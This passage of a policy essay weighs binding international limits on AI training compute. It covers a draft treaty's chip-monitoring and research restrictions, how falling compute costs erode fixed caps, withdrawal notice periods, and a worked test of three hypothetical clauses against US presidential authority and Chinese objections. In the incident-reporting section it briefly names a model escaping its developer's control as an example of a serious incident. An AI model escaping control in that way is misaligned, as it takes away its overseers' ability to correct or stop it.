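The draft treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research into more powerful training methods.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons why voluntary measures would not be enough:

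- Some chip owners would refuse to register their chips voluntarily. Even if many cooperated, each government would assume that the other was hiding some.
- Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a country that set its own limit could pass the danger point without knowing it.
- A country that stopped alone would gain little. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

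*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* adds that humanity may have only one chance to get advanced AI right. This is a serious objection to the Paris method, in which countries are supposed to make stronger promises every five years, because trying again helps only if the world survives the early failures.

Other proposals for binding rules differ in how much they would restrict. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an international limit on the computing power developers use for training. Scholefield and colleagues report that an early version set the threshold at 10<sup>21</sup> operations and had members meet at least once a year to review it. Their own treaty would allow training above a threshold under strict oversight, and let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,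 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international inspection agency and an agreement on advanced chips that would build on existing export controls. China would probably object to building on those controls, because it is their main target.

### How strong is the case for binding limits?

The case for a cap as strict as MIRI's depends on a disputed view of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify their treaty. A government that thought the chance much lower, or worried more about falling behind, might not accept the treaty's drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these include giving up the American lead and opening some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

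A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, and later estimates suggest a faster decline. At that rate, after five years, the length of one Paris cycle, developers could reach the same capability with 1/243 of the computation (3<sup>5</sup> = 243). A fixed cap would therefore allow much more capable models by the next review. This is why the draft also restricts research, though research is harder to check than chips and governments would probably resist limits on it more.

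*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because so many companies, universities and open-source groups develop it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar comparison with climate change, adding that AI moves faster and affects competition more immediately. The large number of developers makes research very hard to control, but it matters less for the largest training runs, because few organisations can afford the chips. A treaty on those runs could begin with two countries, which would have made little sense for greenhouse gases.

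Withdrawal would also matter more than it did for Paris. Other countries kept the Paris Agreement going after two American exits, but a cap that depended on the United States and China would probably not survive the loss of either. Longer notice of withdrawal gives members more reassurance but makes joining riskier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to cooperate with steps to ensure it could not build superintelligence. Finke recommends only four, because a country outside the treaty could build a large data centre in about that time and members might need to respond.

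Supporters of binding limits accept some voluntary steps. In MIRI's plan, the United States and China begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels, tell each other about major training runs and make voluntary commitments before negotiating verified limits. The agreements of 2026 fit the early part of this plan. The risk is that governments will stop there. Climate negotiators moved from voluntary pledges to binding procedures but never returned to binding targets.

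### Three clauses put to the test

The following example is the author's own construction, and no government has proposed these clauses. Suppose an AI agreement open to all countries contained three duties:

1. Each Party shall publish a national AI safety plan every two years.
2. Each Party shall notify the others within 72 hours of learning of a serious AI incident that could harm people in another country.
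3. Each Party shall ensure that nobody in its territory trains an AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

The American test from 2015 concerns the president's own powers, a parent treaty already approved, and existing US law. China objected to legal limits, outside inspection and equal treatment with rich countries.

None of the clauses passes the parent-treaty part of the test. If negotiators applied the test as strictly as they did in 2015, even the safety plan would fail. The table therefore assumes that a president could rely on other authority, as US law probably allows.

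| Clause | President's powers | Existing US law | Chinese objections | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Few, if each country writes its own | "Shall", without the Senate |
| Incident reports | Yes | Only for incidents the government knows about | Inspection, if reports could expose secrets | "Shall" for known civilian incidents; "should" for requiring companies to report |
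| Training cap | Doubtful | No | All three | "Should" without the Senate; "shall" only with the Senate or Congress |

A US president could order federal agencies to write the safety plan without imposing any duty on companies. China already publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it updated in 2025, so it would have little reason to refuse. The clause can use "shall" only because it does not dictate the plan's contents. If the plan had to ban the release of unsafe models, the president would need a new law. Governments could recommend such measures in a separate sentence that uses "should".

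A clause requiring incident reports would need a narrow definition of a serious incident. The World Internet Conference cites OECD data showing more than 7,900 AI incidents in 2024, or over 20 a day. Negotiators might limit mandatory reports to cases such as a model escaping its developer's control or disrupting essential services.

The nuclear accident treaty of 1986 offers a model, and both the United States and China belong to it. Countries "shall" report accidents at nuclear reactors that could spread radiation abroad, but they "may" report others, such as accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could similarly require countries to report accidents with civilian systems and make reporting voluntary for military ones.

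If governments had to report only what they know, they would have a reason not to find out more. The agreement could add that countries "should" require developers to tell them about incidents. Changing "should" to "shall" would need firmer American legislation, although a president might try to rely on the Defense Production Act in the meantime.

**The training cap.** No existing law clearly allows a president to stop a company from training a large model. A binding limit would be another reason to seek approval from the Senate or Congress, by the reasoning C2ES applied to climate in 2015. Even with the Senate's consent, Congress would probably have to pass a law to enforce the cap.

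China could raise all three of its old objections, because the cap would limit its development, require checks on its chips and apply equally to China even though it has less computing power. But the cap might initially restrict American companies more, since they have more chips. Chinese leaders might therefore accept it if the United States also relaxed its export controls, though relaxing them would make the treaty harder to get through the Senate.

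Wording the cap with "should" would make it easiest to agree on but least useful. A president could accept it on their own authority, and China could accept it without legal risk. But neither government could rely on the other to obey it, and a single breach might be enough to cause the harm the cap was meant to prevent.

The finished text would resemble Paris, with binding procedures and a non-binding cap. That result depends partly on the example, which contains two procedures and one cap and assumes a president who wants an agreement. Governments could also use more than one text. *Bypassing the ‘ratification straitjacket’*, written before Paris, explored a climate deal whose parts could differ in legal force and membership, so that the United States could join some of them by executive agreement. For AI, governments could put the safety plans and incident reports in one agreement and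 the cap in a separate treaty among the countries able to train the largest models. The Senate could then reject the cap without taking the United States out of the reporting system.
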